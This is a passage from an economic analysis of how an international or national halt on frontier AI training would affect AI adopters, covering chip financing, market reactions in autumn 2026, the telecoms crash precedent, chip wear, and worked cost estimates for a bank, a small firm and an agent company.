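CICC also modelled a typical five-year project to buy and rent out chips. With loans at 10% interest, the project brings in about 1.44 times the cash it needs for its debt payments. That ratio would fall to about 1, leaving nothing to spare, if the interest rate were 15%, or if yearly revenue fell from $12 million per megawatt of capacity to less than $10 million. A halt could easily reduce rents by that much, because vendors that moved their research chips to serving customers would need to rent fewer chips from others.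 The resulting glut would lower prices for adopters, but it could also bankrupt some of the companies that own the chips.

Long contracts would protect the neoclouds for a time. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) reports that CoreWeave expects $104 billion in revenue from signed orders, though part of that depends on the company delivering the capacity.

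Some suppliers also finance their customers. In September 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips. The same month, it agreed to buy, until 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. Such deals keep orders coming while demand grows. In a halt, Nvidia's sales would probably drop just as its customers needed its financial support.

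### The first trading day after the calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026, so investors in New York could not trade on the news until Monday. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell more than 3% that morning and the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell almost 6%. By contrast, Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, though Amazon fell about 1.6%.

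Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI progress slowed, he said, the large cloud companies would "stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. He compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left the company with much more cash.

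Suppose a cloud company has 100 a year left after running costs. It spends 60 on new data centres, which lets it pay out 40 and increase that payment by 6% a year. At a required return of 9%, the valuation formula gives a value of about 1,333. If the company cut its spending to 10, it could pay out 90, and it would be worth more than before if the payments grew by more than 2.25% a year. Its chip suppliers would lose five sixths of its orders.

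This is fairly good news for adopters, since a cloud company can only earn returns on its data centres by keeping them running. But Luria's argument assumes the companies' biggest customers keep paying. Anthropic alone has promised $895 billion for computing, and a vendor that could no longer train models would try to renegotiate. Large cloud companies would survive that, but their returns could be much lower than Luria implies.

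Dan Ives, a technology analyst known for his optimism about AI, replied that spending was not in danger. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he wrote, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and China was not slowing down. Z.AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, had raised $5 billion that weekend. His argument holds for a slowdown by two companies, but a halt that covered everyone would let the others catch up only to the best existing model. They would still buy training chips for a while, but then that demand would end too.

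Chip stocks were still down at the close, with Nvidia falling 3.36%, the chip designer Marvell 7.32% and the semiconductor index 5.86%, according to iNews24's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (2026). Stocks also fell abroad. SoftBank lost 13% and the Dutch maker of chip machinery ASML lost 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). But the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost only 0.48%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%, while the technology sector, which includes Microsoft as well as the chip companies, lost 1.67%.

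### What one day of trading can establish

Investors had other worries too. Saudi Arabia had shut an important oil pipeline, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at around 90%. *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA, links the stock market's partial recovery that day to easing oil prices.

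Oil and interest rates can't easily explain why chip companies fell while Alphabet rose, so that split is better evidence about AI than the fall in the wider market. But chip shares often move sharply on their own. In early July the same index lost 12% in two days as investors switched from chip to software companies (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). The September fall was half as large, and the index was still up nearly 60% for the year.

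Luria doubted that the laboratories were really slowing down, because none had declared a moratorium on training. President Trump called the threat from AI "a hoax" the same day, which made government action look less likely. So the price changes reflect, at most, a somewhat higher chance of a halt. Even if fear of a halt caused the whole fall of 5.86%, the price alone isn't enough to tell how much more likely investors thought a halt had become. They might have raised its probability by 10 percentage points and expected it to destroy 59% of the value of chip companies, or raised it by 20 points and expected it to destroy 29%.

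Share prices can fall even as conditions for adopting AI improve. In January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that anyone could download. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, which would benefit firms that wanted to use it.

After the September fall, Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters that he would worry if companies began cancelling orders and construction contracts. The fall did not last, and the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, hit a record on 6 October.

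### The autumn sell-off

A much bigger fall followed, with the chip index dropping 15.7% in the eight trading days to 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). CoreWeave was in the worst trouble. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that its bonds had fallen so far that buyers could earn more than 15% a year if the company repaid in full. Several companies also postponed their stock-market listings, including Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator backed by Nvidia.

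Credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure to pay, became more expensive across the industry. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* gives the yearly price of insuring $100 of debt for five years as $2.88 for Oracle, $4.24 for SoftBank and more than $10 for CoreWeave. CICC converts such prices into a chance of default. If *s* is the yearly price as a share of the debt and lenders would recover a share *R* after a default, the chance of default within *T* years is

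1 − exp[−*sT* / (1 − *R*)].

If insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt costs $11 a year and lenders would recover 40% in a default, the implied chance of default within five years is about 60%. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

CICC blames high interest rates combined with fears of an AI slowdown. Some of the funding had already stopped before October. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. The call for pacing came 12 days into September, so it can explain only part of the drop.

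At the end of October the trouble reached larger companies. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that Alphabet fell 13% in a day after growth in its search advertising slowed, partly because people were using its AI answers. This weakens the case that advertising profits can fund AI through a halt, since wider use of existing models might reduce those profits.

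The worst day was 5 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections and voters backed measures to limit data centres. The table compares it with 14 September. It shows closing changes for the two indexes and changes during the day for individual companies. The figures come from Roytburg, Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) and, for Meta in November, Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026).

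| | 14 September: fear of slower training | 5 November: fear of less construction |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor index | −5.9% | −12.3% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −4.4% |
| Nvidia | More than −3% | −9% |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | −2% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | −2% |
| Meta | +1.4% | −3.4% |

If Luria were entirely right, a limit on new data centres would have helped the large cloud companies by forcing them to save money. They still lost value, though less than the market as a whole. One reason may be that they expected to build elsewhere instead of saving the money. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day before that every large cloud company was considering whether to build outside the United States.

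Actual chip sales were still growing quickly. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) puts worldwide sales in September at $172.6 billion, almost two and a half times the figure a year earlier. Soaring memory chip prices account for some of the increase, and customers order chips months in advance, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would order after a halt. Ives still expected the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but now thought their spending growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

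### Anthropic's share offering

Two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest share offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

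Investors hadn't turned against AI in general. In the same autumn that they demanded very high returns from a heavily indebted company that rents out chips, they paid a record sum for shares in Anthropic, whose revenue was growing quickly. The buyers knew that Anthropic's chief executive wanted AI to advance more slowly. But he had ruled out a pause, and the company planned to use AI to speed up its own research. The offering shows that investors will fund a company that supports slower AI development, but they still expected its technology to keep improving.

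The timing of a halt would matter a lot to Anthropic. Shareholders can sell their shares to one another after a halt, but they can't take back the $81 billion. If Anthropic received the full proceeds, it could add them to the money it already had available and pay for more than three years of computing contracts at the first year's rate, even without any revenue. Later payments will be larger, however. OpenAI has postponed its own offering to 2027. If a halt began before then, OpenAI would have to find new investors after the main reason to invest had gone.

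### How the trouble would reach an adopter

If the insurer's claims system uses a hosted model, a halt could affect it by making it more expensive for the host to borrow money for chips. A five-year loan at 10% costs about $26.40 a year for each $100 of chips, and a loan at 15% costs $29.80, or 13% more. Anthropic spends 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. Even if all of that went to chip loans, the higher rate would add only two cents. A company that hosts open-weight models might spend 70 cents of each dollar on chips and have to raise its prices by about 9%. Neither increase would change the insurer's decision, and chip rents would probably be falling at the same time.

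The damage from a supplier's bankruptcy would depend on what it supplied. If CoreWeave failed, its chips would probably stay in use. A US company in bankruptcy usually keeps operating while it negotiates with its lenders, and lenders who hold chips as security need someone to rent or buy them. The bankrupt company would also want to keep its old contracts, because chip rents would have fallen since they were signed. An insurer would be in much more trouble if its claims system came from a start-up that ran out of money. The underlying model would still work, but nobody would maintain the product. A firm can reduce this risk by securing the right to the software and its test data if the supplier fails.

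Companies would also cancel planned data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in November that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk, and Ives expected developers to drop at least 10% of planned AI data centres. Cancellations on that scale could normally leave customers short of capacity, but they would matter less at first in a halt because companies could use their training chips to serve customers instead.

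Smaller budgets might hurt adoption most. According to Axios, a third of American wealth is invested in AI-linked companies, so a 30% fall in their shares would reduce total American wealth by about a tenth. Household wealth is nearly six times the country's yearly output. If households spent three cents less for every dollar they lost, a middling estimate, spending would fall by around 1.7% of output. That is enough to cause a recession, and the insurer's managers might then postpone a $600,000 integration that would have paid for itself. Subscriptions would be safer because they cost so little.

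Recessions can also push firms to automate. The economists Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found in 2018 that US employers in the places hit hardest by the 2007–09 recession raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and that investment there also rose. They concluded that the recession had sped up the replacement of routine work with technology. A firm that has to cut costs may therefore adopt an AI system that pays for itself within a year and drop a more ambitious one.

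### Fibre after the telecoms crash

The telecoms crash of the early 2000s is a useful precedent because funding collapsed while use of the networks it had paid for kept growing. In the five years after a 1996 law opened the US industry to more competition, telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many believed it was doubling every 100 days.

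Telecoms equipment makers had lent to their customers, much as Nvidia invests in its own. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under several oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom collapsed in July 2002.

People kept using the networks throughout. Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main US internet links roughly quadrupled in two years, from 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to 80,000–140,000 at the end of 2002. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from 3% in mid-2000 to 47% in early 2007. Bankruptcy had wiped out shareholders and much of the debt but left the cables in the ground, and their new owners could charge low prices because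 they had bought them for so little.

Broadband's spread after the telecoms crash is evidence against the strongest version of the funding claim, that adoption falls as soon as investors leave. But telecoms technology kept improving after the crash. Engineers learned to send far more data through each fibre by changing the equipment at its ends, and new services such as online video gave households more reasons to pay for broadband. The cable and phone companies that connected homes also had steady revenue to invest. We therefore can't tell from this case how broadband would have spread if its quality had been fixed in 2001.

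Most of the fibre that companies had laid was also unused. AI chips are busy today, so a funding crash without a halt would leave little spare capacity. A halt would free up many chips by ending the work they were doing. Parekh puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of US output, compared with 1.1% for the internet and telecoms at their peak, so a collapse could do more harm to the wider economy.

### Chips that wear out

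The biggest difference is how long the equipment lasts. Fibre can stay in use for 25 years or more. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast.

Meta reported that faulty chips and memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times over 54 days on 16,384 chips. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed each year. Many of the faults were probably repairable, and serving customers may strain chips less than training does.

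More often, a chip goes out of date while it still works. Its owner retires it when newer chips do the same work so cheaply that the old one no longer earns enough to cover its electricity and space. A training halt would slow this, because vendors would stop releasing larger models that need newer chips, and chip designers would have less money to spend. A chip bought cheaply from a bankrupt owner could also stay in use for longer, as the fibre did, although electricity makes up much more of a chip's running cost than of fibre's.

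The table shows an extreme case in which nobody buys more AI chips and every chip lasts exactly five years. The remaining capacity depends on how quickly capacity had been growing, because a fast-growing stock consists mostly of new chips. The last column assumes that capacity had doubled every year and that the vendor, like Anthropic in the earlier estimate, had used 27% of its chips to serve customers and could now use all of them for that purpose.

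| Years without new chips | Capacity left if it had doubled every year | Capacity left if it had not been growing | Capacity for customers (before the halt = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 80% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 52% | 20% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In this case, customers would have more capacity than before for four years, then lose all of it within a year. In practice, owners would keep some old chips running, and companies would buy new ones well before the end if customers were willing to pay for them. The companies would need lenders again to do this, but lenders could judge a loan by what existing models earned instead of betting on better ones. A halt of two or three years might end before any shortage appeared if the research chips were used to serve customers. If the halt left those chips idle, capacity for customers could begin to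 shrink in the first year.

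## Combining the estimates for a particular adopter and halt

A halt would change prices, migrations and vendors' help by different amounts for different firms, so an average across firms would describe hardly any of them. A forecaster will learn more by comparing what one firm would gain from AI over a fixed period with and without a particular halt.

### Five terms

Over the three years from the first day of a halt, the change in the firm's gain is

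*w*(*V* − *p*₁) + *nM* − *uaV* − *u*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) − *H*.

| Term | Meaning | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *w*(*V* − *p*₁) | Gain from ending the wait | *w*: extra months of use because the firm starts sooner; *V*: monthly value of the system before the model bill; *p*₁: monthly model bill under the halt |
| *nM* | Migrations avoided | *n*: how many; *M*: cost of each |
| *uaV* | Improvements forgone | *u*: months of use without a halt; *a*: average share by which newer models would have raised *V* in those months |
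| *u*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) | Price rise, negative if prices fall | *p*₀: monthly model bill without a halt |
| *H* | Vendor help lost | Credits, engineers' time and training that the firm would have received |

The cost of building the system cancels out because the firm pays it in both cases. The improvement and price terms cover only the months in which the firm would have used AI anyway, and the extra months are valued at what they earn at prices under the halt. With the months divided this way, the terms add up exactly to the difference between the two cases.

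A forecaster who subtracts both the forgone improvements and the lost option to wait counts the same loss twice, because that option is valuable only because better models are coming. In the waiting model, for instance, the 0.46 that the firm lost under a halt already accounts for both its gain from starting earlier and its loss from the missing improvement.

Migrations raise a similar problem because the new model may also be better, as it was for Casey and colleagues. *M* should therefore be the full cost of migrating, and any improvement in results should be counted in *a*.

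A firm can use progress to get better work for the same money or the same work for less, but not always both. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the price per token falls by 98% a year, much faster than the tenfold estimate. A forecaster who counts that whole saving in the no-halt case shouldn't also count every improvement in models that cost as much as today's. The examples below treat progress as better quality at today's price.

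Treating lost vendor help as a higher integration cost too would count it twice. A fall in AI shares like the one in September 2026 does not need a separate term, since it affects an adopter only through prices, vendor help and the wider economy.

The sum is the change in the firm's gain. That gain can fall even when the firm adopts sooner, so the effect on adoption needs its own column.

### Three adopters

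Unless a source is named, every number in these examples is assumed.

The bank is considering a system worth $100,000 a month, with a model bill of $10,000. Building and approving it takes nine months, and each later migration costs $400,000, mostly for testing and approval. New models would add 10% of the original value each year. Vendors replace the model yearly, so a system started now would need three migrations in three years, while one started on the next model in three months would need two. Without a halt, the bank would therefore wait three months.

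How much a bank must revalidate depends on its country and its own policies. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with guidance that leaves out generative AI and that they will not enforce, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of those regulators. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still meet general expectations about managing risk. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Krishan Kumar Sharma of Citi has proposed going further, with formal validation of every generative AI system before use. Singapore is moving towards closer supervision. Its guidelines cover AI bought from other companies and take effect in October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The requirements for controls over a system's whole life follow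 a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

The small firm pays $200 a month for ten chatbot subscriptions that save it $1,000. It has nothing to migrate, and new models would add 20% of the original saving each year.

The agent company sells a product that earns $100,000 a month before a $40,000 model bill. New models would add 40% of the original earnings each year. The product has a 4% chance of being overtaken each month, so the company can expect about 18.5 months of sales in three years. A long halt lowers that risk to 2%, which adds 6.8 months. For this company, *w* is the number of extra months of sales. Competition forces it to pass half of any change in its model bill on to customers.

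A migration costs the agent company $50,000, though the code may need little work. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined thousands of code changes that open-source projects made to leave retired models. The median change added six lines for applications that only send instructions to a model, 63 for agents, 155 for systems that search documents and 693 for those built on a fine-tuned model. These line counts leave out most of the testing, and few of these projects face a bank's approval process.

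### Three halts

| Assumption | Six months, one country | Three years, international, chips moved to inference | Open-ended, international, most chips shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress lost during the three years | Half a year | All of it | All of it |
| Pay-per-use price | Unchanged | Halved | Doubled |
| Subscription limits | Unchanged | Looser, worth $100 a month to the small firm | Tighter, costing it $300 a month |
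| Migrations avoided | Half of one | All | All but one |
| Vendor help lost | None | None | $200,000 for the bank, $100,000 for the agent company |

The halved price is close to the earlier estimate of how far freed compute would lower prices if demand were fairly elastic. If the halt instead shut down 90% of chips and the price elasticity were about 1.4, prices would roughly double. Vendors short of chips would probably also withdraw some older models early, so the bank and the agent company would each have to migrate once.

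Foreign vendors keep training during the six-month halt, so the agent company's monthly risk falls only from 4% to 3%. This reduction lasts until the halt ends, when progress resumes at its old rate without catching up.

### The nine results

The amounts are in thousands of dollars over three years, with small roundings.

| Adopter and halt | Ending the wait | Migrations avoided | Improvements forgone | Price or limits | Help lost | Net | Use of existing models |
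|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, six months | 0 | +200 | −120 | 0 | 0 | **+80** | No clear change |
| Bank, three years | +285 | +800 | −480 | +120 | 0 | **+725** | Starts three months sooner |
| Bank, open-ended | +240 | +400 | −480 | −240 | −200 | **−280** | Starts sooner if it can get capacity |
| Small firm, six months | 0 | 0 | −3.3 | 0 | 0 | **−3.3** | Unchanged |
| Small firm, three years | 0 | 0 | −10.8 | +3.6 | 0 | **−7.2** | Slightly heavier use |
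| Small firm, open-ended | 0 | 0 | −10.8 | −10.8 | 0 | **−21.6** | Lighter use |
| Agent company, six months | +60 | +25 | −325 | 0 | 0 | **−240** | Almost unchanged |
| Agent company, three years | +480 | +50 | −880 | +185 | 0 | **−165** | Product lasts longer |
| Agent company, open-ended | +275 | 0 | −880 | −370 | −100 | **−1,075** | Product lasts longer if the company survives |

The only clear gain is the bank's under the three-year halt. Its $80,000 gain from the six-month halt is too small for us to be sure it isn't a loss, since it would disappear if vendors kept to the retirement dates they had already announced. The bank couldn't finish its system within the six months, and might wait to see whether the government renewed the halt.

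The small firm loses under every halt because it already gets each new model for the same fee. Even in the worst case, its subscriptions save it $500 a month more than they cost, so it keeps them, and a survey that counted users would show no effect.

The agent company's results hold only if it survives the full three years. Without a halt, it could expect to earn roughly $1.9 million over that period. If it needed new investors and a halt drove them away, it could lose nearly all of that, even in the three-year halt, for which the table shows a loss of only $165,000.

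### Where the signs change

The yearly improvement matters most across the nine cases, and the cost of a migration matters most to the bank. The next table varies both for the bank under the three-year halt, with amounts again in thousands of dollars. At the two lower migration costs, the bank would not have waited for the next model anyway, so it gains nothing from the halt ending a wait.

| Cost of each migration | Improvement of 5% a year | 10% | 20% | 30% |
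|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | +30 | −220 | −730 | −1,235 |
| $200,000 | +480 | +230 | −280 | −785 |
| $400,000 | +965 | +725 | +245 | −235 |

A bank with expensive approvals and a settled use gains from the halt, while one that can change models cheaply usually loses. Better testing could shrink the first bank's gain. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* says automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%, though McKinsey sells advice on this. A 50% cut in the bank's migration cost would reduce its gain from $725,000 to $230,000. Most banks have not yet automated to that extent. Only 4% of the European banks that McKinsey surveyed had built dedicated tools for validating generative AI, and *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that almost a third of banks had partly automated their tests.

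The agent company would gain from the three-year halt if new models increased its earnings each year by less than about a third of their original level, instead of by 40%. A company whose product mainly corrects the current model's mistakes could easily be below that threshold. The small firm would gain only if the improvement were below about 7% a year.

Prices matter more in the open-ended halt. The bank would roughly break even if its model bill did not rise. But an open-ended halt doesn't have to shut down most chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which inspectors monitor the chips and existing models stay in use. If such a treaty lowered prices as much as the three-year halt does, the bank would gain $725,000 instead of losing $280,000.

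### Minimum support periods

A government could require vendors to keep every existing model available for the length of the halt or three years, whichever is shorter. In the open-ended case, this would save the bank $400,000 by avoiding its one forced migration, turning its $280,000 loss into a $120,000 gain.

Vendors would have to reserve chips for models that few customers use, which would be expensive when chips are scarce. A cheaper rule would let them retire a model after a year's notice. Kim found that 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models, which were retired with 60 to 114 days' notice, came after the shutdown date, compared with 13% for one OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. By Kim's estimates, doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by 61% to 65%. A late migration doesn't always mean an outage, since some of these projects were not in active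 use. The OpenAI service also required customers to rewrite their code, which may have made them plan earlier.

Vendors may not offer longer notice unless someone requires it, because only 8% of the migrations in the study moved to another vendor.

A support guarantee could undermine a halt by keeping a dangerous model in service. *The Closing Window* (2026) would permit inference on existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous, but says that more dangerous models would need monitoring even after training stopped. A guarantee would therefore need an exception for safety withdrawals, so some adopters would lose their model despite the guarantee. Vendors might also use their obligation to support models to argue for more training than repairs require.

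### Notice of the end date

With a promise that the halt will not end before a certain date, the bank would know it had at least until then to recover its costs, and no one would be committed to resuming training on that date.

A fixed expiry date has a disadvantage for safety. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the remaining time preparing to speed up afterwards, and that lobbyists would have a date to organise around. A minimum term would reduce these risks but not remove them, and would make it harder for a government to lift the halt early if researchers solved the safety problems.

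Finke recommends a five-year agreement with a possible two-year extension, and would let a country withdraw after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Developers took about four months to complete the fastest large data centre so far, and signatories would need to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that was building one. But adopters would discount the five-year term if members could leave on four months' notice. The bank, for example, needs nine months just to build and approve its system. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, which would give the bank time to finish its system and use it for 15 months.

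The date also has to be hard to move. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash by two months, and Kim found no rush to migrate before either date. Adopters may respond just as weakly to the end date of a halt that governments have already extended once.

Finke imagines raising the training limit in steps instead of removing it at once. That would spare adopters a sudden jump, but each step would give them a new model to wait for.

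### Security fixes and new knowledge

A halt could leave room for repairing and updating existing models. Scher and colleagues treat any training of a model that existed before the agreement as "post-training" and cap it at 10²³ FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 40 times that much computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the cap would allow a vendor to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 170 billion more tokens. That should be plenty for fixing faults and teaching the model about several years of new laws and software.

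Few other proposals are as specific. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set any thresholds. Their upper limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and only the draft treaty gives a figure for further training of existing models. An adopter therefore can't tell from the word "halt" alone whether its vendor would be allowed to repair a model.

This permission is the easiest of the conditions to abuse, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with little computation. A vendor could also split a large run into several "updates" unless the limit applied to their combined computation. The draft treaty requires runs above 10²² operations to be approved, monitored and restricted to approved methods. Those checks would cost money and delay urgent fixes.

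The bank might not want every update, because each could require new tests. Vendors could release security fixes separately and let customers refuse the rest. Otherwise, one knowledge update a year could cost the bank as much as yearly migrations do now.

### Minimum inference shares

Requiring vendors to use part of their compute for customers would help all three adopters. Rodriguez and Cox list a proposal to require 80% for customers and allow 20% for research and development. A vendor that now uses 27% for customers would have about three times as much capacity for them. But the 20% for research and development is four times what the 70/25 regime would leave for openly making models more capable, so the proposal would slow that work rather than halt it.

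A minimum share would not protect adopters if governments shut down most chips, because even all of the remaining tenth would be little more than a third of what customers have now. Adopters would need a guaranteed amount of capacity instead. A Semafor columnist argues that today's models could drive years of innovation and growth if companies built more data centres. Even if that is right, a halt that stopped construction could lose much of the benefit.

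The drawback for safety is that more chips stay ready for training. AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against a rush to train if an international agreement collapsed. Refitting the chips so that they could only run models would also be safer, but someone would have to develop and install the equipment first.

Monitoring would affect firms that run models themselves. The draft treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. A bank with such a cluster would have to move it or accept inspectors on its premises.

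### Public help with integration

Governments could replace lost vendor help with grants, training or shared test cases. Tewari argues that cheaper tokens may do little for a firm whose main problem is using AI well. Under a halt in his model, raising a firm's starting capability from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the break-even use-case value from 1.14 to 1.03. Cutting the integration cost by 10% would have the same effect.

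Grants are wasteful if most recipients would have adopted anyway. If only one in five recipients of a $100,000 grant adopted because of it, each additional adopter would cost the government $500,000. Test cases and integration templates that many firms can use are probably better value, especially if they also make later migrations cheaper.

*After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that the US Congress turn data centres stranded by a crash into a public cloud. This could give small firms and hospitals cheap access to existing models, though the government would have to pay for electricity, staff and replacement chips. The plan would also sustain AI research and development that companies stop funding, which under a halt would have to stay within the training limits. Public help could also weaken a halt more slowly, because the extra sales would give vendors more money to spend on training after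 the halt ended.

### What to measure in the first months

The useful early evidence is about decisions and supply rather than live systems, since a bank that started on the first day would have nothing in service for nine months.

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Vendors' retirement notices and postponements | Whether firms are avoiding migrations, or vendors are withdrawing models to save chips |
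| Prices in signed contracts, usage limits and response times | Whether freed chips are reaching customers |
| New integration contracts, and banks' requests to validate new systems | Whether firms have stopped waiting |
| The end date that firms expect, and the length of their contracts | Whether firms believe the halt will last |
| Start-up credits and waiting times for vendors' engineers, by customer size | Which adopters are losing help |
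| Where customers of failed AI companies go | Whether closures reduce adoption or move it to other products |

Adoption was already growing before the halt, so a rise in integration contracts alone would not show that the halt caused it. Firms that only buy subscriptions are a useful comparison group because they have little reason to wait for new models. If custom projects sped up while subscriptions kept growing at their old rate, the likely explanation would be that firms had stopped waiting. If both slowed, the cause would more likely be higher prices, lost help or a recession.

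At banks, the best figure is the share of validation work that goes to new systems rather than to revalidating old ones after a model change. A rise in that share would suggest that the bank's engineers are using the time they save on migrations to build new systems, though total validation work could stay the same.

Researchers could also track migrations in public code, as Kim did. The median migration came 39 days after the old model's shutdown, so for the first few months of a halt, these figures would still reflect retirements from before it.

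The comparison needs a large sample. If 5% of firms with a successful pilot normally start a full system each quarter, and a halt raises that to 7%, researchers would need about 2,200 such firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They should also survey firms before a halt begins, because firms may remember their earlier reasons differently once it starts. The survey should let firms answer that today's model would be profitable but they are waiting for a better one, an option missing from the published surveys.
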